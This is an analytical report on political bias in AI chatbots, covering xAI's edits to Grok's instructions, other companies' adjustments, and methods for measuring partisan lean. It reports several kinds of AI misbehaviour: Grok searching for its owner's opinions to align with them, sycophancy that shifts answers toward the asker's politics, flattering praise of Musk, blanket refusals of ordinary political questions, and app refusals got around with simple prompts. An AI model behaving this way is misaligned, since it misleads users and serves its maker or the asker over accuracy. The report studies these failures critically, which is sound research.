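xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that this broke its policies. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that the company did not say who had done it, and that Musk, who grew up in South Africa, often shares claims of this kind and posted several more just after the incident. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that the person had circumvented its review of prompt changes. Software companies normally keep a log of who changes what, so xAI could probably have identified the account, or at least said how senior its holder was.

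Around the same time, Grok's answers cast doubt on the Nazis' murder of six million Jews. This may have been a side effect of altered instructions. Grok gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci a text that it presented as those instructions, which included general scepticism towards mainstream accounts, but chatbots often invent such texts. By 21 May Grok was again answering questions about both South Africa and the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources, so this reversal was visible in its answers. xAI also promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock.

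Both unexplained edits suited Musk. If rogue employees were equally likely to act for or against his views, both edits would suit him one time in four, so this pattern is weak evidence that he ordered them. But employees may also act on a guess about what the owner wants. Babuschkin said an engineer hid criticism of Musk because they "thought it would help", which did not require an order from Musk.

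### The instructions of July 2025

Musk announced the next change. In June a user complained that Grok had described right-wing political violence as deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk replied that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 21 June he asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found many false claims among the replies, including that second-hand smoke doesn't exist and that Covid vaccines had killed millions. It is unknown how many of these statements xAI used, if any.

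On 4 July Musk wrote that Grok had improved significantly. Over the next few days xAI added the instructions, described earlier, about biased media and "politically incorrect" claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Quiroz-Gutierrez could not establish whether Musk was responsible for the new instructions.

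On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from Grok's system prompt the same day. xAI also suspended the account's replies that evening.

xAI later gave its most detailed explanation of any of these cases, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update brought back some discarded instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. By removing lines one at a time, xAI found three that caused Grok to imitate the extremists it was talking to. They encouraged Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep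 things engaging.

The timing fits the code update as the cause, because sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific on 7 July is 6 p.m. Eastern on 8 July, about when Grok's account first called the posts an error, according to Czopek. The "politically incorrect" line was also in use before the update, while the worst posts came after it. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) instead attributes the episode to a rogue employee, but that resembles xAI's explanations for the February and May incidents, and xAI blamed no individual in its July statement.

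Musk's personal role is better documented in this case than in any other. On 12 July he wrote that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt", in a post reproduced by Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing answers and "mechahitler", and blamed the material in the underlying model. The post shows that the controlling owner, who had been the Republicans' largest donor in 2024, was personally working on the instructions that shape Grok's political answers, although his wish to avoid both outcomes is compatible with aiming for the middle.

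### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes looked up Musk's views when users asked for its opinion on a contentious subject. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, and 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch got similar results on several other subjects.

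In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, and its displayed reasoning included the point that Musk's stance could provide context "given his influence". It then answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

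Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither told it to follow Musk or even mentioned him. The system prompt required sources from all sides on controversial questions. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches and produced a table of arguments for both sides, although he had asked for a one-word answer. He concluded that Grok probably looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line of Grok's reasoning that supports this guess: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

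eWeek writes that a July update told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts. That conflicts with the prompt Willison obtained, and he had better evidence, although a repeated prompt can be incomplete and wouldn't reveal anything Grok had learned in training.

On 15 July xAI confirmed Willison's explanation, saying that Grok 4 reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, and then searched for statements by xAI or Musk to align itself with the company. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gives the new instruction, which requires answers to come from Grok's independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A few days earlier, xAI had also promised to fix the underlying model. The prompt change is documented, but a convincing check of the model fix would require asking Grok Howard's question a few dozen times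 before and after the fix and counting the searches for Musk.

### The New York Times analysis

None of these incidents shows whether Grok's politics changed on ordinary questions. The New York Times tried to measure that in an analysis published in September 2025, which The Decoder describes in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They added the system prompts that xAI had used on various dates to recreate earlier versions of Grok and compare them. In all, they examined thousands of answers.

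When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the prompt of 16 May declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the prompt of 6 July, which followed Musk's complaint about "legacy media", it answered that data and analysis associated the left with more violent incidents. The July answer doesn't strictly contradict the June answer that had annoyed Musk, because one side can commit more attacks while the other kills more people. But it was much closer to what Musk wanted.

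By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of 41 political questions, mostly those about government and the economy. That day, xAI added an instruction not to trust the mainstream media blindly. Grok's answer on the number of genders changed from potentially infinite on 8 July to two by 11 July, when it called the earlier idea "subjective fluff".

Social questions such as abortion and discrimination were an exception. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers on them still leaned left, while heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* says they had moved further left. Either way, the prompts did not move every subject in the direction Musk wanted. heise also reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts shifted Grok's answers significantly to the left, and that xAI undid this within days. On 15 July it restored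 an earlier prompt that permitted "politically incorrect" answers.

xAI sells businesses a version called "Unprompted Grok", which lacks the instructions that xAI chose to add to the public version. It answered the same questions much more neutrally, about as neutrally as ChatGPT and Gemini did. The public version's extra slant therefore came largely from those instructions rather than from Grok's training.

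Reusing old prompts with the same underlying model is a good way to isolate their effect, because any difference in the answers must come from the prompt or from chance. But the method misses anything xAI changed in training or in the surrounding code, and xAI attributed the worst posts of 8 July to that code.

The number of answers that moved right is also weaker evidence than it seems. More than half of 41 could mean only 21, and if every answer had moved left or right at random, at least 21 would have moved right in half of all such tests. The concentration of changes in economic subjects and the similarity of some new answers to Musk's complaints are better evidence.

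Around 10 July, a user asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects.

The new answer may not have come from an edit Musk ordered, although his promise makes that the obvious explanation. xAI changed Grok's prompts on about five of the ten days from 6 to 15 July, so a complaint on a random day had roughly an even chance of being followed by a change the next day. That same week, users caught Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions. If Grok 4 gave the new answer, it could have found Musk's posts about birth rates without any edit.

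The Times showed that xAI's instructions moved Grok's answers, mostly to the right, and that several of these shifts followed Musk's public complaints. It could not show who wrote each instruction or what Musk told his staff in private. The shifts to the right also don't prove that the resulting answers were right of centre, because Grok's business version resembled ChatGPT and Gemini, which most tests place left of centre. Musk could therefore argue that he was correcting a real lean to the left.

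Musk's control over Grok also had limits. eWeek quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, as saying that Grok still criticised Musk and his positions every day. Editing a prompt is quick, but a short instruction can have effects its writer did not intend, as the events of 8 July showed.

### Grok since the summer of 2025

In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk absurdly, telling users that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that the posts then began disappearing, apparently because xAI was deleting them, and that Musk said users had manipulated Grok.

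The date, some of the answers and Musk's explanation are available in this case, but no change to the prompt or the training is known. Musk's explanation, that users tricked Grok with leading questions, can be tested by replacing his name with those of other billionaires. If he is right, Grok should flatter them just as readily. If it flatters only Musk under the same wording, the cause lies in Grok or its instructions. Deleting the posts made this test harder, because researchers need the original questions.

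By autumn 2026, Grok's search sources had come to matter at least as much as its prompt. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes an October study by Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, in which Grok 4.7 usually recommended Republicans when the researchers made it name one candidate per race. In a smaller test of 30 races without web search, it refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. So its preference for Republicans depended on what it searched for and found. It referred to a conservative Christian voting guide in 39% of its answers and to posts on X in 41%.

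The researchers also noticed that a request to Grok's API carried about 1,240 tokens (word fragments, perhaps 900 English words) that they could neither see nor remove. These could be political instructions or, just as easily, ordinary directions for using the search tool. The study tested Grok at only one point in time, so it doesn't document a change. It does show how xAI could change Grok's answers without changing the published prompt, since adding or dropping a few sources might reverse its recommendations.

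### Meta

When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it said it had tried to reduce a left-wing lean, which it blamed on the kind of training data available on the internet. Meta reported that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers about half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok.

Llama 4 was a new model, so Meta changed its training data, design and post-training together. Both Llama 4 and its predecessor are free to download, so outsiders can compare their answers, but they can't tell which change caused the differences. Most chatbots are harder to compare across versions, because a company that offers a model only through an app can withdraw the old version, leaving outsiders unable to test it.

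No documents show that Mark Zuckerberg was behind the change in Llama 4, though he had reasons to want it. In January 2025 he had ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and said that recent elections felt like a cultural tipping point towards free speech. But Meta didn't mention any instruction from him in its note on Llama 4, and no internal message linking him to the change has become public. It could equally have come from engineers who had seen the many studies that place chatbots left of centre.

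Robby Starbuck became Meta's adviser on political bias when the company settled his lawsuit in August 2025, four months after Llama 4 came out, so he can't have caused the change Meta announced in April. It is hard to say what he has changed since then. He and Meta jointly said the company had made great progress on bias since they began talking, but they published no list of changes or comparison of answers.

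To test whether Starbuck influenced Meta's chatbot, a journalist would need answers it gave before that August on subjects where he has campaigned, such as companies' diversity programmes. If later answers changed on those subjects but not on taxes or foreign policy, that would suggest his influence, while a general change would more likely reflect a new model. The known pressure on Meta in this case came from a lawsuit, not from its owner.

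### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google announced its restriction on election answers in December 2023 and extended it during 2024 to countries holding elections. Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer and pointed the user to Google Search. Google described this as caution about a new technology.

In February 2024, an Indian minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, accused Google of breaking Indian law after Gemini said that some experts considered Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist. The complaint led some observers to suspect that political pressure was behind Google's policy. Google had announced the policy two months earlier, so the complaint could not have prompted it, but it may have affected how broadly Google applied the policy in India.

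The restriction outlasted the American election. In March 2025 TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined basic political questions and sometimes would not correctly name the sitting president. Google called the latter an error. Nothing on record suggests that Larry Page or Sergey Brin asked for this. Refusing all political questions is also a poor way to help a favoured party, because it withholds facts and criticism about both sides.

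OpenAI's election measures in 2024 were narrower. ChatGPT directed people who asked how to vote to an official information site, and in the month before election day it refused more than 250,000 requests to make images of candidates. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and that October OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors on a test of roughly 500 questions that it had designed itself.

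GPT-5 appeared two weeks after Trump signed his order on "woke AI". That is too little time to train a model, so the order can hardly explain most of the change, though it might explain why OpenAI published its results that autumn. No document connects the reduction to Greg Brockman or Sam Altman, and GPT's remaining lean doesn't suggest that Brockman's donations shaped it. In Convovo's test, GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always chose the Democrat, and without web search it still did so in 24 of 30 races. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is objective by default and that a forced choice through the API doesn't reflect how people normally use it. The consumer apps did at first refuse to choose, but Parikh said he got around this with simple prompts.

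OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how political answers can change by accident. A model that agrees too readily will agree with a conservative about gun rights and with a liberal about gun control, so a tester who posed as only one of them would have seen a partisan shift that nobody had ordered. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

Anthropic has described its adjustments in more detail than most AI companies. Since early 2024 it has rewarded Claude in training for answers that fit certain character traits, including that a reader should not be able to tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. In November 2025 the company published this method and its own test of even-handedness, and said it regularly updates Claude's system prompt for the same purpose.

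A few weeks earlier David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of promoting "woke AI". The even-handedness training began more than a year before his accusation, so the accusation can't have caused it, but it may well have influenced the decision to publish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused political quiz questions more often, which could be a result of this training or of some unrelated caution, and it isn't possible to tell which from the answers. There is no public evidence that Dario Amodei or an investor gave an instruction to favour a party.

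For all four companies, the public record contains announced changes and possible political pressure, but no documented order from an owner or executive to favour a side. This offers limited reassurance, because their chatbots mostly answer in private and most of the before-and-after figures come from the companies themselves. Musk, by contrast, discusses his interventions in public.

### Which explanation fits

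In these cases, an owner may have ordered the change, an employee may have acted alone, the company may have corrected a real bias, or the model may have inferred what its maker wanted. Each cause should produce different answers and leave different records inside the company.

| Explanation | What the answers would look like | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's order | They follow the owner's views, even where these differ from the party's | A message from the owner that predates the change |
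| Employee's initiative | A sudden and often clumsy change, soon reversed | A log naming the employee, with no request from above |
| Correction of a real bias | They move towards a centre defined beforehand, and stop there | Test results from before the change, and equal effort against slant the other way |
| Model's inference | They depend on whether the question mentions the model's own opinion | The behaviour fades when testers hide who built the model |

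The summer of 2025 offered an unusually good test of whether an owner had ordered changes to a model's political answers, but nobody seems to have used it. Musk was quarrelling with Trump while xAI was pushing Grok to the right. If xAI was serving Musk personally, Grok's answers should have become harsher about Trump and more conservative on the economy. If xAI was serving the Republican Party, or only offsetting a left-wing lean, there was no reason to expect harsher answers about him. Researchers could still run the old prompts and compare the answers about Trump, as long as xAI keeps the same models available.

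*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compares the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, with those on Wikipedia. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version reads as if a more conservative author had written it. The biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's America PAC spent money show no extra bias, which counts against the narrower claim that Musk had the model favour the candidates he paid for. This finding does not rule out an order to make the whole encyclopedia more conservative. However, Grokipedia also portrays the most liberal politicians as further left than Wikipedia does, which a simple order to favour Republicans would not explain.

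The explanation that employees acted on their own rests almost entirely on xAI's statements about February and May. The speed of both reversals supports it. So does the clumsiness of the May edit, since an owner trying to persuade people would be unlikely to bring up South Africa in answers about baseball. But a company embarrassed by its owner's order would reverse it just as quickly. The two cases look worse together because the same safeguards failed both times. A promise of neutrality has little credibility if one employee can break it, regardless of whose idea it was.

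Independent tests had found a left-wing lean before Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic made their changes, so the best defence of those changes is that they corrected a real bias. This also explains part of what happened at xAI, but it less easily explains xAI's decision to undo the leftward update that followed the antisemitic posts and restore the "politically incorrect" line. xAI may have been correcting an overshoot, but it published no measurements showing where it thought the centre was.

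The best explanation for Grok 4's searches is that the model was inferring what its maker wanted, since the behaviour depended on the word "you" and xAI confirmed the mechanism. A tester could check for this in another model by asking it the same political questions under two system prompts, one naming its real developer and the other naming a competitor, and comparing the answers over a few hundred runs. If the answers moved towards the views of whichever company the prompt named, the model would be making the same kind of inference.

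Such a finding would clear the owner of having given an order, but the developer would become responsible once it knew about the behavior and left it in place. In July 2025, users exposed Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions. Until then, xAI could say that it had never intended them. If it had left them in place afterward, Musk's opinions would have kept shaping the answers by the company's choice.

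## Measuring whether a model leans to one side

Old system prompts and Musk's posts show that xAI changed Grok, but not where Grok's answers ended up relative to other models or the public. To measure that, researchers ask several models political questions and score the answers. The results depend heavily on the method, as one study found Grok to be the most left-wing model and another found it reliably Republican.

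### Questionnaires

The oldest approach is to give a chatbot a quiz written for people. In the Political Compass Test, respondents rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements, and their answers place them on an economic scale and a social scale. Pew Research's Political Typology Quiz has 16 questions and sorts Americans into groups ranging from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

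Brookings gave both quizzes to its seven chatbots in autumn 2025. The researchers asked every question three times, each in a new chat, and kept the most common answer. If a chatbot refused, they told it up to five times to pick one of the options. Compared with results that David Rozado published in 2024, only Grok had clearly moved to the right, and only on the Political Compass. It still came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. When rating each party out of 100 for Pew's quiz, nearly every chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined to answer, but Gab's Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

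The Political Compass has more right-wing statements than left-wing ones, so a tendency to agree with statements moves a score to the right. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified 36 of its statements as right-wing, 20 as left-wing and 6 as neither. On their scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), someone who ticks "agree" for everything scores (36 − 20) / 62 ≈ +0.26. Language models tend to agree with statements but still score well to the left, so the imbalance probably makes their lean look smaller than it is.

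A single score also doesn't show how far a model will go when asked to argue a case. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write a short essay on each of the 62 statements and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge how far each essay agreed with the statement. They then had each model repeat the task while playing each of eight extreme characters, such as a left-wing authoritarian. By default, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 landed in almost the same spot near the centre. But the positions GPT-4 would argue covered 45% of the political map, while DeepSeek-V2's covered only 6%. A speechwriter with strong views would therefore find GPT-4 far more useful.

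The form of the answer may also affect where a model appears to lean. DeepSeek-R1 came out near the centre when it wrote essays in Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's study, but tied for furthest left among six models when it picked options in Törnberg and Schimmel's. This doesn't show that the format alone caused the difference, because the essay study ran its free models on local computers and may have used a smaller version of R1.

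OpenAI has objected that quiz questions rarely resemble what people ask a chatbot, and Brookings concedes the point. A voter is more likely to ask for help with a letter to a senator than to rate a statement about globalisation.

### Matching requests from opposing sides

Anthropic's test of November 2025 comes closer to that kind of use. It has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, for tasks such as persuasive essays, analysis and humour. One request in each pair is from the left and the other from the right, such as a request for an essay supporting the Democratic approach to healthcare and a request for one supporting the Republican approach. A grading model reads both answers and judges whether they are equally thorough and well argued, and whether the tested model was equally willing to help with both requests. It also records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges the opposing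 view.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs of requests, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Meta had advertised Llama 4 as able to articulate both sides. Meta's figure of under 1% unequal refusals could still be right, because a model can accept both requests and write one essay much better than the other.

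Brookings criticised both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests for a lack of transparency. The criticism is more justified for OpenAI's test, because Anthropic published its requests and its instructions to the grader, so anyone can rerun its test with a different grading model.

The method measures how well a model serves people who already know which side they want. It reveals little about how a model answers open questions, such as whether the minimum wage should rise. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still give conservative answers to open questions. Grok 4's 96% is therefore compatible with the New York Times' finding that xAI's instructions had pushed Grok's answers to the right that July.

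### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's test of October 2025 covers about 100 topics, each with five questions that range from strongly liberal in wording to strongly conservative, with a neutral one in the middle. A grading model scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
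- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without a good reason

This breakdown is more informative than a single position on a left-right scale. Two models could both favour Democrats, one by announcing its opinions and the other by leaving out Republican arguments, and the second model's bias would be much harder to notice. But outsiders can't check the scores, because OpenAI published the categories and some examples but not the full set of questions.

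OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That percentage is of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If 1% of answers were political, up to 1% of those could show such signs. ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a rate of 0.01% would mean 250,000 biased answers daily.

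### Asking people, or sorting the arguments

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge slant so that they didn't have to define the centre themselves. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. They also asked the raters to suggest questions, and added some of those. Stanford's business school reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven.

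The main strength of this evidence is that raters from both parties saw a slant. If only Republicans had seen one, it might have reflected their own distance from the centre. But raters judge how an answer sounds, not whether it is accurate, so they could rate a correct report of an inconvenient finding about climate change as slanted and a smoothly written falsehood as neutral.

*AI's Political Architecture*, published in Hall's newsletter Free Systems, covers major models released by late summer 2025. It reports that Americans judged the answers of Musk's Grok to contentious questions to be the most left-wing. If those answers were produced without the public version's system prompt, the ratings would not reflect the effect of the instructions that the Times found so influential.

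The Washington Post used a simpler scoring method in June 2026. It put political questions to six chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the shares with only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
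| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude in 57%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

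This scoring counts every one-sided answer as a lean, whatever the subject. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. A reader may reasonably doubt that leaving out such an argument made the other five models biased. The charge of bias is stronger for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's answers on the death penalty, because they argued against it and most Americans have long supported it.

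Arya's result is odd because the model gave conservative answers to almost every question in Brookings' quizzes. Gab may have changed the model between tests. Or training may have taught Arya to choose conservative answers more thoroughly than it taught it to argue for them, in which case a quiz would exaggerate how conservative Arya is in conversation.

### How many questions a comparison needs

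Small gaps between models often mean nothing. Take two models that are even-handed in 94% and 97% of pairs, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were. If a tester gives each model n pairs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores. With 200 pairs each, this gives

1.96 × √( (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.97 × 0.03) / 200 ) ≈ 0.041

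or 4.1 percentage points. The gap of 3 points is smaller than that, so it could easily be chance. With Anthropic's 1,350 pairs the margin falls to 1.6 points, and the gap is probably real.

With about 365 pairs, the margin of error shrinks to 3 points, but a test of that size would detect a true 3-point gap only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 750 pairs.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Anthropic's test has an average of nine pairs per topic, and a model that handles abortion badly in an essay may also handle it badly in a joke. If results within a topic had a correlation of 0.4 (an invented figure), the margin would grow by a factor of √(1 + 8 × 0.4) ≈ 2.05, to 3.2 points. The two models would then be indistinguishable even with 1,350 pairs. However, giving both models the same requests usually makes the comparison more precise. Adding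 pairs does not correct for a grader that favours one side.

The Post's percentages are all consistent with a set of 30 questions. With that many questions, the margin of error for most comparisons is 20 to 25 points, so GPT-5.5's 40-point lead over Grok is well beyond chance. Arya, Claude and Grok are too close together to rank, and the gap between Claude and Grok would be a single answer.

### Making the model choose a candidate

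In October 2026, Convovo and Tapan Parikh asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, reconstructed the study's design from the published code and data. On 21 October, Convovo and Parikh asked each model about 479 congressional and governors' races, giving it the name of the race but no list of candidates. They told the model to name one candidate and not to hedge, and let it search the web. They asked each question three times, for a total of 1,437 answers per model.

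| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |

Counting all answers, GPT picked the Democrat 75% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 66% of the time. The widely reported figures of 97% for GPT and 92% for Grok are higher because they leave out refusals and minor candidates. The difference between the models is large on either measure, and Begeek reports that they agreed in fewer than 10% of the races.

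A forced choice shows how consistently a model prefers one side, but not how strongly. A model that found the Democrat slightly better in every race would score 100%, the same as one that considered every Republican unfit for office. The question also leaves out what the voter wants, which a human adviser would ask about first. No recommendation is neutral without that information.

Miyazaki and Hall used a better design in their study of an election in Japan. They described invented voters with different policy views, genders and home regions to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and recorded which of eleven parties the models recommended, for a total of 36,300 observations. An American version could compare how often a model wrongly favors each party's candidate. If a model recommended the Democrat to 20% of the voters whose views matched the Republican's, but recommended the Republican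 to only 5% of those whose views matched the Democrat's, the difference would be hard to explain by anything except a lean.

The searches in Convovo's study offer some clues about how each model reached its choice. GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok looked up immigration, taxes, energy and crime. GPT sometimes searched for the Democrat without searching for the opponent. Grok compared the two more often, and was more likely to pick the Democrat if the Republican was involved in a major controversy, so it doesn't appear to have followed a simple rule to name the Republican.

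OpenAI objected that a test through the API doesn't reflect normal use of ChatGPT. Parikh replied that once simple prompts got past the apps' refusals, the recommendations resembled those from the API. OpenAI is right that the 97% is not an estimate of what ChatGPT's users see. Parikh's reply shows that a determined user can get a similar recommendation, but without a count of attempts it doesn't show how often that happens. The API result still matters because other businesses build products on the API, and because OpenAI's Model Spec makes objectivity the default for the model itself, not only for ChatGPT. OpenAI could answer that the user explicitly asked for a recommendation, but the user didn't ask for a Democrat.

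### Why Grok's results conflict

The main results for Grok look contradictory when set side by side.

| Test | Version of Grok | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, autumn 2025 | Paid app | Pick answers in two quizzes | Moved right on one, left of centre on the other |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Grok 4 | Fulfil matching requests | Even-handed in 96% of pairs |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Answer political questions | Only left-leaning arguments in 40% of answers, more than only right-leaning |
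| Convovo, October 2026 | Grok 4.7, API with search | Name one candidate | Republican in 92% of answers that named a major-party candidate |
| Convovo, October 2026 | Grok 4.7, API without search | Choose from a list of candidates | Refused all three times in 441 of 479 races |

Part of the explanation may be that the Post and Convovo tested different models. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that Grok 4.6 had just come out and that Musk expected 4.7 within three to four weeks. So at least two new versions came out between the two tests, and xAI could have changed Grok's politics in either.

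The Post also asked about issues, while Convovo asked about people. A model can argue for higher taxes on the rich in June and recommend a Republican in October without having changed, just as some voters agree with one party on most policies but vote for the other.

Search is the best-supported explanation, because Convovo tested the same version of Grok with and without it. With search, Grok named a candidate in about three-quarters of its answers and often cited conservative sources, including the website of the campaign group Turning Point Action in 23% of them. Without search, it almost always refused. GPT, also without search, refused all three times it was asked in only 43 of the 479 races. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice is largely fixed in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, while Grok's depends on what it looks up.

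That conclusion is plausible, but the large comparison doesn't fully support it because the researchers changed two things at once. In the run without search, they also listed the candidates and their parties in the question. The words "Republican" and "Democrat" could themselves have made Grok more cautious.

Finally, the same model can give different answers through an app and an API, as the apps' refusals showed. Grok's API also adds hidden text to each request, so even a test that supplies no system prompt may not measure the model alone.

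A researcher could separate most of these causes by giving one version of Grok both the Post's questions and Convovo's, with and without search, through both the app and the API. Both teams have published their code, so these eight runs would take little work. Repeating the API runs on Grok 4.3, if xAI still offers it, would show how much the model itself had changed.

### How the answer depends on who asks

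All of these tests rest on the assumption that a model has one political position. Törnberg and Schimmel tested that assumption in April 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They first put 1,643 questions to each model with no information about the asker. They then repeated 587 of those questions under six conditions that differed only in what the asker said about themselves. The first round produced 9,858 answers and the second 21,132, for a total of 30,990.

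Most of the questions came from Pew surveys, so the researchers could check whether a model's answer was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the results were:

| What the asker said | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77%, depending on the model |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
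| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

All six models leaned left when they had no information about the asker and right when the asker appeared to be conservative, even though the question and answer options were the same. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards the asker's apparent beliefs.

An audit that uses only one prompt can treat two quite different models as equivalent. GPT-5 and GPT-4o scored almost the same on the Political Compass, −1.07 and −1.12, when the asker said nothing about their politics. When the asker was conservative, GPT-5 moved to +0.47 and GPT-4o only to −0.50. A newspaper choosing between them for its website would want to know that GPT-5's answers depend much more on the reader's politics.

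Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the usual left-leaning result is partly sycophancy, with models tailoring their answers to an auditor they take for a liberal. When they asked the models who was probably asking the questions, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which option that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, close to the 87% for an asker who claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

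Their own follow-up makes me doubt how much of the lean this explains.

The researchers also had the asker claim to be an ordinary American, a student doing homework or a retiree filling in a mailed survey. The answers barely changed. The largest shift to the right was 0.035 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.47 on the same questions when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. If the models were mainly flattering a presumed liberal professor, the retiree should have received noticeably different answers. Most people who reveal nothing about their politics probably get the same left lean that audits find.

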